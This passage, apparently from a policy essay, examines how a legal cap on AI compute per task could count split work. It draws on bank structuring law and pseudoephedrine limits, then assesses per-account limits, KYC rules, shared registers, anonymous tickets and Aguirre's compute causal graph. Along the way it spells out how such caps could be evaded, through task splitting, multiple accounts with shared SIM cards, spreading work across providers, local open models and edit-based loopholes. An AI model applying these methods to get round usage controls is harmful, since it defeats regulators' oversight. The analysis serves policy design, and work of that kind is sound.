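Much of the disagreement was about whether splitting is wrong in itself. The government argued that nobody splits deposits innocently, so intending to avoid the report was enough to prove bad intent. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, answered that splitting is "not inevitably nefarious". Her examples included a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and people who fear that a report will attract burglars or alert a former spouse. She also cited an old example in which bank checks of $20 or more carried a two-cent tax,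 and a careful person could legally pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

The decision badly damaged prosecutions because investigators had rarely collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. Within nine months, Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. The shopkeeper in Ginsburg's example now commits a crime, even if he earned the money legally and paid tax on it. A shopkeeper can still legally deposit $9,500 twice a week if that is simply what the till holds.

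### Millions of reports

Institutions filed 21.5 million currency reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), along with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which they must file when they suspect a transaction may involve a crime. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the currency reports filed from 2014 through 2023, though some agencies also use copies on their own systems. In a GAO survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called currency reports important to their investigations. But 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient.

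Currency reports seldom start a case. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has criminal investigators, and FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report of any kind from the system. Of those, 9.2% began with a currency report, or about 1% of all investigations. But two-thirds of the investigations had a currency report on the main subject, so the reports seem more useful as records to search than as alerts.

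Many of those records exist because a bank added transactions together. In the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 89.1% of the investigations with any currency report had at least one aggregated report. The IRS doesn't give the share for ordinary customers, so we can't tell from this figure whether suspects split their cash more than other people do.

FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40, for a total of $73 million a year at the current volume. Bankers who thought that too low gave GAO figures from $10 to $81 per report, which would put the annual total between $215 million and $1.7 billion. A reporting threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%, but three-quarters of the agencies GAO surveyed thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

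Officials told GAO that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to stay under it, which makes them easier to notice. The access figures don't capture this. A bank that suspects a customer of splitting transactions to stay under the threshold must file a suspicious activity report, and in 2023 FinCEN counted more than 500,000 reports of such structuring, roughly one in nine of all suspicious activity reports. Some of these customers probably just didn't want to give personal details. Bankers said people sometimes cancel a large deposit or break it up when they hear about the form, and the bank then has to report them anyway.

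Banks only occasionally share information with each other about suspected laundering. The law allows it, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. When investigators already have a suspect's name, FinCEN can ask nearly 14,000 institutions to search for that person's accounts. But if someone who isn't yet a suspect makes small deposits at ten banks, probably no one will add them up.

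### Adding up cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that is also used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days at shops and pharmacies, according to *New Combat Meth Law Limits Consumer Purchases* (2006), a notice from the food retailers' association FMI. Shops must keep the medicine where customers can't reach it, check photo ID for all but the smallest packages and record the sale in a logbook.

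A buyer who took the daily maximum would reach the 30-day limit on the third day. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *CMEA General Information* describes an offence by the buyer as well as the shop's duties. It is illegal to knowingly buy more than 9 grams at retail in 30 days, so somebody who knowingly buys 3 grams at each of four shops in a month has broken the law. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the buyer was trying to evade the limit, though they must prove intent to evade in cash cases.

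A limit like this is possible because honest customers need far less of the drug than it takes to make methamphetamine on any scale. The usual maximum adult dose is 240 milligrams a day, or 7.2 grams over 30 days, so a person could take it every day for a month without reaching the limit.

Even here the unit caused some confusion. FMI told shops that the limits came to 36 pills of 120 milligrams a day and 75 in 30 days. But 36 of those pills weigh 4.32 grams, more than the daily limit of 3.6. This is probably because the law counts only the active base, while the weight on the label includes the salt it is bound to. FMI's daily figure allows for the salt, but its monthly figure doesn't. Drafters of compute caps, who have to choose between tokens and FLOP and decide whether hidden reasoning counts, could easily cause worse mistakes.

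A paper logbook shows a shop only its own sales, so some states adopted electronic tracking, mostly through a system called the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). The shop enters the buyer's identification before the sale, the system compares it with purchases at other connected shops, and the shop can refuse a sale that would take the buyer over the limit. Staff don't need to suspect or look for a link between purchases. A cap covering several AI providers would need something much closer to this system than to anything banks have.

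### Groups of buyers

GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) found that discoveries of methamphetamine labs and their waste fell through 2007, after state and federal restrictions on pseudoephedrine sales, and then rose again. Electronic tracking helped enforce the limits but didn't reduce the number of labs, mainly because of "smurfing", as Houck (2013) explains in *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*. In smurfing, an organizer recruits people who each buy up to the legal amount and hand it over. Ten buyers can collect 90 grams a month without having a purchase blocked, because each stays within the limit. Other buyers used several fake IDs, according to PBS's *Meth at the State Level*.

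Smurfing wasn't the only reason for the rise. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* notes that producers had also found a new technique for making small batches. The limits stayed the same while the process changed. The same could happen to a cap fixed in tokens or FLOP, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing.

Some states went further and required a prescription. GAO concluded that this "appears to have contributed to reductions in lab incidents", with limited effects on the healthcare system and unclear effects on consumers, according to Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have on meth* (2013). This is plausible because an organizer who could once recruit anyone with a driving licence now needed people who could each convince a doctor to write a prescription. Requiring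 a prescription is also the most burdensome rule for everyone with a cold. The closest equivalent for AI would be requiring approval before starting a large task.

Later evidence is weaker. *Smurfing in Small Toxic Meth Labs* draws on interviews with 77 policymakers and law enforcement staff in five states, so it records what officials believed about the laws but can't measure their effect. There are also signs that production moved elsewhere. Weinstein, of the National Alliance for Model State Drug Laws, pointed to news reports that seizures at the Mexican border had risen sharply while the number of American labs fell, and questioned whether the restrictions had reduced demand at all. AI users can similarly avoid compute caps by moving a job to a foreign provider or running an open model on their own hardware.

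### Choices for a compute cap

The two regimes give different answers to nearly every question that an aggregation rule has to settle.

| Question | Cash at a bank | Pseudoephedrine |
|---|---|---|
| Whose transactions count together? | Those by or on behalf of one person | Those of the buyer on the ID |
| Over what period? | One business day | One day and 30 days |
| Across which sellers? | All US branches of one bank | All shops for the buyer's own limit; connected shops for blocking a sale |
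| Must the seller know of the link? | Yes | No, where a registry matches IDs |
| What happens above the limit? | The bank files a report | The shop refuses the sale |
| What is the customer's offence? | Splitting in order to avoid a report | Knowingly buying more than the limit |

Under a cap of 1 million tokens, a job could be split into 130 calls of 1 million tokens each. If a customer made all 130 calls through one account in one day, a law modelled on the bank rule would require the provider to add them up and report the customer. A customer who made one call a day for 130 days would never trigger a report, but would be committing a crime if they spread the calls out to avoid being reported. The offence wouldn't stop the job, and it would deter people only if investigators had some chance of noticing.

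Copying the medicine rule would be much stricter. Its 30-day limit is 2.5 times its daily limit, so a cap in the same proportion would allow 1 million tokens a day and 2.5 million in 30 days. One customer would need 52 such periods, or more than four years, to finish the job, though 52 people could finish it in 30 days. The cap would also make ordinary work impossible, since the average session in Carlini's compiler project used more than 1 million tokens. No cap on AI use can leave plenty for honest customers and too little for dishonest ones, as the limit on cold tablets does, because a software company may use thousands of times more computing than somebody planning a cyberattack.

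### Where AI use differs

AI calls are far more numerous than large cash transactions. The copying campaign in Anthropic's June letter made 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, more than the number of currency reports American institutions file in a year. Counting calls is easy, but people would have to review whatever the count flagged. Splitting AI work is also much easier than splitting cash. Dividing $100,000 into amounts that avoid a report takes at least ten trips to a bank counter, on different days or at different banks, while an orchestrator can send 130 calls in a few seconds.

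Adding up compute by account could also produce uninformative totals. Investigators complained to GAO that large aggregated reports mix unrelated transactions and hide the money trail, and one bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties. A company that gives all its staff access to a model through one account would similarly produce a total that mixes unrelated work every day.

Identity checks are also weaker for AI. A pharmacist compares the buyer's face with a photo ID, though some people still got through with fakes. Many AI customers never meet anyone, and tens of thousands of servers relay requests for users in China, hiding who sent them. Know-your-customer proposals for computing would narrow this gap but wouldn't prevent smurfing, because the recruits can all show genuine ID. Pooling results is also easier with AI, since members of a group can copy answers to each other for free.

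The biggest difference with AI calls is that splitting them is usually innocent. Officials who defend the cash threshold say much of its value is that people who split deposits stand out. People who split work to stay under a compute cap wouldn't stand out, because AI agents routinely divide work into small calls.

A law against splitting a task "for the purpose of evading" a cap would leave these ordinary users alone, which is a strong reason to include a purpose test. But purpose would be hard to prove. Ratzlaf had no other reason to visit so many banks, but the user with 130 calls can nearly always give another reason for splitting the work. That reason may be true, because chunked reasoning can make a long job cheaper as well as keep each call under the limit. Prosecutors would have to show which reason mattered, although they might have better evidence than in a cash case if the orchestrator's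 settings contained an instruction to keep each call below the legal cap.

That instruction might come from someone other than the user. A software company could sell an orchestrator that keeps every call under the cap by default, to customers who have never heard of the cap. After *Ratzlaf*, Congress removed the need to prove that a defendant knew splitting was illegal, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant was trying to avoid a report. Here, only the company would be trying to avoid the cap. The structuring law also covers people who help with splitting, which is how the casino employee in the limousine became a defendant.

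## Counting per customer, within one provider and across several

The simplest way to add up split calls is to count everything a customer uses in a day or a month, without working out which calls belong to the same task. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that a customer's total is an upper limit on any one of their tasks. A customer who used 800,000 tokens today can't have broken a cap of 1 million tokens per task today. But a customer who used 3 million may have run one large task or three hundred small ones, so a limit on the total also restricts people with many small tasks. It restricts someone evading the cap only if all of that person's accounts count as one customer.

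### Twenty-six days or twenty-six accounts

Suppose the law allows each customer 5 million tokens a day. The split task from the earlier example needs 130 million tokens, so one account finishes it in 26 days. With 26 accounts, it takes one day. In general,

time = total / (accounts × limit).

As long as each provider counts only its own traffic, an account at another provider helps as much as a second account at the same one. One account at each of ten providers gives the user 50 million tokens a day, enough to finish the task on the third day. The user may not have to change models, since Ansari notes that Anthropic's models are also available through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

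The formula leaves out the time the calls take to run. If a task is a chain of 130 one-hour calls, and each must wait for the one before, it takes at least about 5.4 days however many accounts the user has. Five accounts are enough to reach that minimum, so a sixth would not make the task finish sooner.

So a daily limit slows a task down without preventing it. The delay could matter a great deal for an attack on a software flaw that the owner will patch next week, but it matters much less to somebody who can wait a month.

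### Which window, and whom it catches

A fixed window restarts at a set time, such as midnight. With a daily limit of 5 million tokens, a customer can use 10 million within minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling window prevents this by allowing only 5 million in any 24 hours. The difference is small for a long job. A user with one account who starts just before midnight needs a little over 24 days with fixed windows and 25 with rolling ones.

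The length of the window matters more. A limit of 150 million tokens in 30 days allows the same average rate as 5 million a day, but the whole split task fits inside it, so one account could run the task in a day. To stop that, the law would need a much lower monthly limit, such as 30 million. The table applies all three limits to some invented customers.

| Customer | Use | 5 million a day | 150 million in 30 days | 30 million in 30 days |
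|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evader in a hurry | 130 million in one day | Over | Within | Over |
| Patient evader | 5 million on each of 26 days | Within | Within | Over |
| Analyst surveying 130 companies once | 130 million in one day | Over | Within | Over |
| Programmer with six agent sessions a day | 6 million on each of 20 days | Over | Within | Over |
| Shop with a customer-service chatbot | 6 million every day | Over | Over | Over |

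The limit of 150 million catches only the chatbot, whose largest task is answering a customer's question. The lowest limit catches both evaders, but also the three ordinary customers. No window can separate the analyst from the hurried evader, because they use the same amount at the same time.

A limit of 5 million tokens a day would hurt larger projects more. Carlini's compiler took about 150 million tokens a day for two weeks, and under that limit it would have taken 14 months. A company with 10,000 employees on one account would have 500 tokens a day per employee, which is less than a page of text. The law could give large companies a higher limit, but at 5 million per employee the company's total would be 50 billion a day, and one employee could run the split task without anyone noticing.

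### What providers already count

Providers already have nearly all the numbers they would need for this. According to Ansari, who collected the documentation of four large providers in May 2026, all four also limit how fast customers can use their models. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. That is 43 million input tokens a day, more than eight times the invented daily limit of 5 million. Its highest standard tier allowed up to 10 million input tokens a minute, so a customer there could reach the invented limit in 30 seconds.

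These quotas ration capacity and discourage abuse, and a legal limit would need to total usage differently. OpenAI sets its quotas for each organisation and model, and Amazon for each model and region, so a customer can often get more by switching models or regions. A per-customer rule would have to add up the customer's usage across all of them. It would probably also have to convert tokens to FLOP, because larger models use more computing per token.

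A provider could add up a customer's use over 30 days from just the time and token count of each call, without keeping the prompts that long. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but lets some customers arrange for it to retain none of their content.

The main weakness of counting per customer is that providers may not know who the customer is. The four providers know which account made a call, but Ansari distinguishes this from full know-your-customer checks. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. A provider can therefore count an account's tokens exactly without knowing how many accounts a person has.

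### What an extra account costs

Many services try to stop people opening lots of accounts by requiring something that costs money, such as a phone number, for each one. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out what happens when several accounts can share it. Suppose a phone number costs K and can verify up to m accounts, and each account also has a cost c that it can't share. If every account has its own number, g accounts cost

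g × (K + c).

If the accounts share numbers, they cost

K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c,

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

They applied this to prices other researchers had collected for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, added just over half a cent per account. At those prices, 26 accounts cost $3.79 with a separate code for each. With shared SIM cards, they cost $2.39 at the higher card price and 99 cents at the lower one.

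Maleki and colleagues conclude that a service overestimates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 if it assumes the attacker pays for a separate number for each account. At the average price Carlini paid per token, the 130 million tokens in the split task would cost about $1,200. Even at the overestimated cost, the 26 accounts would add only 0.3% to that, and they would cut the time from 26 days to one. Accounts with an AI provider may cost more to set up, because they usually need a way to pay. Some of that money also buys tokens, as with the $5 payment that moves a customer to OpenAI's first paid tier.

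Making phone verification more expensive would be a poor remedy. With SIM cards at 42 cents, an attacker with a large batch of accounts buys SIM cards instead of single codes, so raising the price of a code by a cent costs an honest customer a cent and the attacker nothing. Limiting each number to three accounts works better because it removes the saving from sharing a number among many accounts, but it only brings the attacker's bill back up to $3.79. The limit costs a customer with one account nothing extra, though it could inconvenience a family or small firm that shares a number.

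A limit on how many accounts can share an item, such as a phone number, helps more when that item makes up more of each account's cost. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, limits how many of its volunteer-run servers can use one internet address, and in 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this cut the cost of controlling a quarter of one group of servers by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address compared with the other costs of running a server. If AI providers required a passport check for every account, that check would be most of the cost, and sharing phone numbers would save very little.

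Their model leaves out identity checks and the use of one phone number at several services. The second omission matters here because, if ten providers each allowed one account per number, three numbers would be enough to open 30 accounts. However, an evader's accounts are easier to link when they share a phone number or payment card, as some operators in the distillation campaigns found.

### Know-your-customer rules

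A know-your-customer rule requires another person for each extra account, rather than another phone number. The evader would need 25 recruits, just as the buyers of cold medicine needed recruits. If each wanted $20, they would add $500 to a token bill of $1,200. That would deter some people but not a well-funded group.

The first detailed know-your-customer proposal for computing covered training and left inference out of scope. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted the US government to make cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing, keep records on them and report those that match a high-risk profile. They preferred this to a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because a cloud company can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can take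 back an exported chip. They wanted the threshold set in total operations, which a provider can estimate from the chip-hours it bills.

Heim and colleagues compared spreading a training run over several providers, so that none sees a total above the threshold, to structuring in banking. They therefore wanted providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a customer renting that many would stand out long before the total reached the threshold. They also argued for a threshold only slightly above what current models need. The next generation usually takes about ten times as much computing, so its developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers to stay under the threshold, and would struggle to find that many with enough chips.

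Neither argument works for a split inference task. By the same figures, one H100 performs about 1.85 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the whole task of 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP needs about a day and a half of one chip's computing. The task's rate of use wouldn't stand out at any provider, and even a small one could handle it.

Thorough identity checks are also practical for training mainly because so few customers train frontier models. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting the procedure banks use for high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owner. Such a report would expose somebody who hides behind 26 shell companies, but no provider could afford one for each of millions of accounts. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, although they think similar measures could help there.

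Governments have taken up parts of this, mainly to support export controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described this as a proposal in a March 2025 version. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

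In May 2025 the Commerce Department replaced a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports with guidance. According to the research company Kharon, cloud services used to train or run models for Chinese-headquartered developers may need a licence under the guidance, but only if the provider has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that knows less therefore has fewer duties, as with the bank rule on linked deposits.

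A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres with advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so they can't avoid it by using a subsidiary in another country. A data centre can hardly comply without finding out who owns its customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping people from getting around existing export restrictions. The rule restricts who may have access and doesn't limit how much compute other customers use.

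American rules of this kind also raise problems under other countries' privacy laws. Heim and colleagues expect a duty to report on European customers to face the same objections as two earlier agreements on transferring data to the United States, which the European Court of Justice struck down.

### A shared register

If each provider checked identities separately, a customer could still have one account at each of ten providers. To count usage across those accounts, the providers would need a shared register like the one for cold medicine. Before starting a call, a provider would look up the customer's remaining allowance and reserve the most that the call could use. Afterwards, it would return whatever the call didn't use.

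The register would have to count tokens while calls are running. If providers reported their totals only at midnight, a customer could use the full 5 million tokens at each of ten providers before anyone added them up. But if every call needs a check and the register fails, either all the providers have to stop or the limit has to be suspended. Reserving tokens in larger blocks would reduce the number of checks, but it would hold allowance at one provider that the customer might want to use at another.

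Even if it stored no prompts, such a register would show which AI services a person uses, when, and how heavily. Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and that it's unsettled whether laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow it. The register could delete its records at the end of each window, so a daily limit would require storing much less data than a 30-day one. Whoever ran the register would also see every provider's sales, which are commercial secrets. Heim and colleagues call for a way to exchange such information that protects privacy and respects antitrust law, but they don't design one.

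### Tickets without names

Cryptography offers a way to enforce a limit per person without recording who used what. Suppose a public office gives each person five digital tickets a day, each good for 1 million tokens at any provider. The office has to know who collects the tickets, but it doesn't need to know where they go. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, makes this possible:

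1. The user's software picks a random serial number m and a random number r to disguise it. It sends the office m × r^e, where e is a number that the office has published.
2. The office checks that the person still has a ticket to collect today. It then signs by raising what it received to a secret power d. The office has chosen d so that r^(e×d) = r, so the result is m^d × r.
3. The software divides by r. This leaves m^d, a valid signature on a serial number that the office has never seen.
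4. To make a call, the user gives the provider m and m^d. The provider raises m^d to the power e and checks that the answer is m. It also checks a shared list to make sure nobody has already spent m.

All this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large number, which keeps outsiders from working out d. In practice, the office would sign a scrambled version of the serial number to prevent forgeries.

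With these tickets, the 130-million-token task takes one person 26 days, no matter how many accounts or providers they use. The providers share only a list of spent serial numbers. The office would have to change its signing key every day so that old tickets expire. Otherwise, a person could save tickets for 26 days and run the whole task in one day.

Twenty-six people could still pool their tickets by giving them all to one user, and nobody could tell because the tickets have no names on them. A register with names would at least give investigators something to examine. The privacy would also be incomplete if customers still paid by card. A company would need tickets of its own, which raises the problem of the 10,000 employees again.

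### Use that nobody meters

These rules all depend on a provider counting tokens. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on rented or privately owned chips.

With rented chips, the cloud company usually knows how many hours a customer used but not how many tokens the model processed. It could use the chips' capacity to calculate the most the customer could have processed. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, 5 million tokens take 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 78 minutes. A daily limit calculated this way would catch nearly everyone who rents a chip for an afternoon, including people using it for graphics or scientific work. The company could try to distinguish these uses by signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which software identified the type of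 AI job with 95% accuracy, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator.

Nobody counts usage on privately owned hardware. A server with eight H100s could in theory finish the split task in just over four hours. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would need less than two days, compared with 26 days on one metered account. Some networks also divide a single request among computers in different places, so no operator handles all of it. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern inference and found none adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines.

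Open models are weaker than the best commercial ones, but this matters less when a task is split into small calls. The cheapest model for MAKER's million-step puzzle was one that anyone can download. A user could also run the easy calls on an open model at home and send only the hard ones to a provider. If 80% of the tokens stayed at home, the provider would process 26 million, and one account could finish the job on the sixth day.

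For models outside any provider's control, Ansari falls back on governing the chips. One such measure, also mentioned by Heim and colleagues, is a register of who buys and sells advanced chips. The register could list the owner of the eight-chip server, but not how many tokens the server processed.

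## Counting all the computing that served one goal

A limit on each customer restricts people with many small tasks, and a group can get around it by pooling allowances. Limiting the total computing used for each goal would avoid both problems. A company could run any number of small jobs, and 26 people working on one large job would share a single allowance. However, it is hard to decide which calls served the same goal.

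### The compute causal graph

Aguirre (2025) gives the fullest definition in *Keep the Future Human*, which argues that governments should stop companies from building autonomous, general AI that is smarter than people. Among other measures, the essay proposes a hard limit on the computing behind any single AI output, whoever did that computing. Its appendixes explain how to count that computing, using what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph.

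The graph for an output, such as a written report, contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes the computation used to write the report, to produce anything the model read, and to train the model. If the model read a summary by another model, all the computation behind that summary counts too, and so on back through earlier inputs. The tracing stops only where a human has made "a significant change to the input". A computation is counted unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

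Output Compute is the total compute in an output's graph, including training. The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the chips it runs on. Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP on Output Compute and 10^20 FLOP per second on the Inference Compute Rate. The companies that create or host models, not end users, would have to comply.

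Suppose that in the 130-call job, 129 calls each do a part and the last call combines their results. Any of them could have changed the final answer, so they all count, and the total is 130 million tokens, or 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. It doesn't matter how many accounts or providers the user had, or whether the calls took a day or a year. The splitting overhead counts too, so the user's total is higher than if they hadn't split the job.

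Aguirre's own limits are much too high to affect this job, because they are meant to prevent superintelligence. By the essay's rough conversion, 10^20 FLOP per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which could do the whole job in about a quarter of a second. The job would also barely change Output Compute. If training the model took 10^26 FLOP, the job would add less than a millionth of that, so a per-task cap would have to leave out training and count only the inference in the graph.

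Other proposals don't set a compute figure for a single task. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and their thresholds apply to training, post-training or processing speed. Only Aguirre and Miotti set a strict limit on speed, and Miotti's is 10^19 FLOP per second. President Biden's revoked order required large computing clusters to be reported if they exceeded 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

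### Caches, saved answers and human edits

A provider can store the processed form of a text that many calls share, so that it only has to process the text once. If 130 calls begin with the same 100,000 tokens of background, this reduces the background tokens processed from 13 million to 100,000. The graph handles this sensibly, because it includes only computations that were performed and counts each one once. But if a provider shared its cache between customers, the stored computation would count in full towards each customer's task, even if the customer didn't know it existed.

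Saved answers cause more trouble. In the graph, any later question that uses the findings of the 130 calls starts at 130 million tokens. This closes the gap that Osogami pointed out, but it also gives small tasks very large token counts. An agent that used Carlini's compiler to build a small program would start at more than 2 billion tokens, unless a human had significantly changed the compiler first. As AI writes more of the world's software and documents, nearly every task would start over the limit.

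Whether discarded attempts count depends on who discards them. If software picks the winner by a vote, the losing attempts count, because a different answer from one of them could have changed the result. But when developers train several models and a human chooses one, Aguirre doesn't count the rejected models. Applying the same exemption to answers would create a large loophole. A user could run 130 full attempts at a problem, read them and keep the best, and only that attempt's 1 million tokens would count, even though the other 129 attempts raised the chance of success from 2% to 93% in the earlier example.

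Editing between calls creates a similar loophole. The count restarts if the user makes a "significant" change to a handoff, but Aguirre doesn't define "significant". In a chain of 130 calls, keeping every stretch within 1 million tokens takes 129 edits. At five minutes each, the edits would take nearly 11 hours, so the user might have a program make them and claim that a person made them.

The cut-off exists because a programmer who reads each result and decides what to do next contributes a great deal. A narrower version would remove from the count only the calls whose output the person replaced. If someone rewrote one paragraph of a ten-paragraph handoff, the calls that produced the other nine would still count.

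Nobody could reconstruct such a graph across several companies afterwards. Aguirre wants companies to begin with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically attested computing total to every output. The next provider could then add its own computing to that total. But a user can copy the text without the total, and the text will look like something a person typed.

Adding up the labels can also count the same work many times. Suppose a planning call uses 1 million tokens, 128 further calls each read the plan and use another million, and a last call uses 1 million to combine their answers. Each of the 128 answers is labeled with a total of 2 million, so the last call's label comes to 257 million tokens for a job that used 130 million. To avoid this, the labels would have to identify the computations they count as well as give their sum.

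### Other rules for what to count

In *Compute Thresholds*, Dalrymple (2023) had already proposed a recursive count to reduce the risk of accidents during AI training. If a developer fine-tunes model X to make Y, and then fine-tunes Y to make Z, the compute for all three counts towards Z's total. Above a "Frontier" threshold, inspectors would watch the training run and could pause it. Above a higher "Horizon" threshold, the rules would forbid the run by default.

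Dalrymple stops the tracing at a date instead of at a human change. Data that provably existed before September 2021 needs no further accounting. A date is much easier to check than the significance of an edit, and nobody can restart the count by rewriting a paragraph. But with a fixed date, the problem of saved answers gets worse every year. A per-task cap could use a moving date, such as 30 days before the output, but a user could evade that cap by waiting 30 days between calls.

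The proposal also includes a common unit, the "standard FLOP", which gives less weight to less precise arithmetic. A 4-bit multiplication counts as 0.7 and a 16-bit one as 1.2, so running a job at 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce its count by about 42%. The thresholds would rise slightly every day and fall when researchers found ways to do more with the same compute. A per-task cap would need similar adjustments, or users could fit larger and larger jobs under it.

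*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers seven principles for counting what goes into developing a model. They don't cover the model's use, though several would also work for counting the compute used on a task. Ansari notes that even the most detailed framework for cumulative compute under the EU AI Act is limited to training and leaves enforcement at the inference stage an open problem.

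Casper and colleagues would count everything a project uses, including branches the developer later discards, because companies would move work into any category that didn't count. They point out that DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million for its V3 model, which left out the cost of training R1, the stronger model that V3 learned from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended excluding discarded branches. For a per-task cap, counting discarded branches is the better rule, since otherwise the 130 attempts would count as one.

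Open resources that a developer gets free from others would be exempt, partly because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. Using a compiler that anyone can download, for example, would add nothing to a task's compute total. A developer could abuse the exemption by publishing half-finished work and then building on it, so regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so. Companies with a formal agreement to work together would count as one developer, but unrelated developers would not.

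The principles also allow estimates, as long as developers explain them in an itemised report that auditors can check. Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for cost, because a bill is easy to audit even when a provider doesn't reveal how much compute it used. Someone who spread the 130 calls over ten providers would have ten bills adding up to about $1,200, but the bills wouldn't show whether all the money went on one task.

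### A shared ledger for one task

Software can already enforce a limit on a whole task, though for data rather than compute. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a system of the same name that sits between AI agents and a company's database. Ordinary access rules check each query separately, so an agent can gather a great deal through many permitted queries. In FactGate, a person approves a task with a budget, and all the task's queries go into one ledger. If the agent delegates work to other agents, their queries use the same budget. The ledger lists the facts the task has already drawn on, and only new facts count against the budget.

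Wu's example is a table of five rows, each with an ID, a department and an amount. The task may receive up to 6 values as results, and the database may use up to 12 facts to produce them. A third limit allows up to 7 "outcomes", which are the conditions tested and the distinct answers given. The agent asks for the ID and amount from every row whose department is S, and three rows match. For each matching row, the database uses four facts: the row's existence, its department and the two values shown.

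| Query | Results | Facts relied on | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID and amount where the department is S | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The same request, split into one query for IDs and one for amounts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A page with two of the three rows | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first request, limited to amounts above 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An exact repeat, by the agent or a delegated agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are now 6, 12 and 7, so the budget is used up. A query about department T needs new facts, so FactGate blocks it whether it comes from the original agent or a delegated one. Splitting the request from the start wouldn't have helped, because the IDs and the amounts together still come to 6 results and 12 facts.

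Wu tested FactGate with a sequence of 100 queries, some of which depended on earlier answers. Ordinary row-by-row permissions allowed all 100. FactGate had a budget of about 70% of the distinct facts in the sequence. It answered 36 queries, refused the 37th and released nothing after that.

The accounting is slow. A new query took 22 to 144 times as long as querying the database directly, and in the worst case the time rose from 0.9 to 130 milliseconds. Wu ran all the tests on one laptop-class machine. The system also supports only a limited range of queries, and accepted 22 of 40 new ones written by a language model.

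### What a compute ledger would need

A ledger for compute would be simpler in one respect, because it could add up the calls without working out what was new in each. Repeating an AI call uses more compute, whereas repeating a database query reveals nothing new. In Wu's largest test, working out the facts took most of the time. On one of the smaller queries, the system took about 50 milliseconds without any fact accounting, far less than an AI call that runs for seconds or minutes.

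The harder part is getting orchestrators to cooperate. A compute version might work like this:

1. Before the first call, the orchestrator registers the job and receives a signed task number with a budget.
2. It attaches the number to every call at every provider, and passes it to any subagent or tool that makes calls of its own.
3. The provider refuses calls without a valid number and charges the others to the task's ledger, in the same way as a shared register would charge a customer.
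4. When the budget runs out, every provider refuses further calls for that task, or the legal duties begin.

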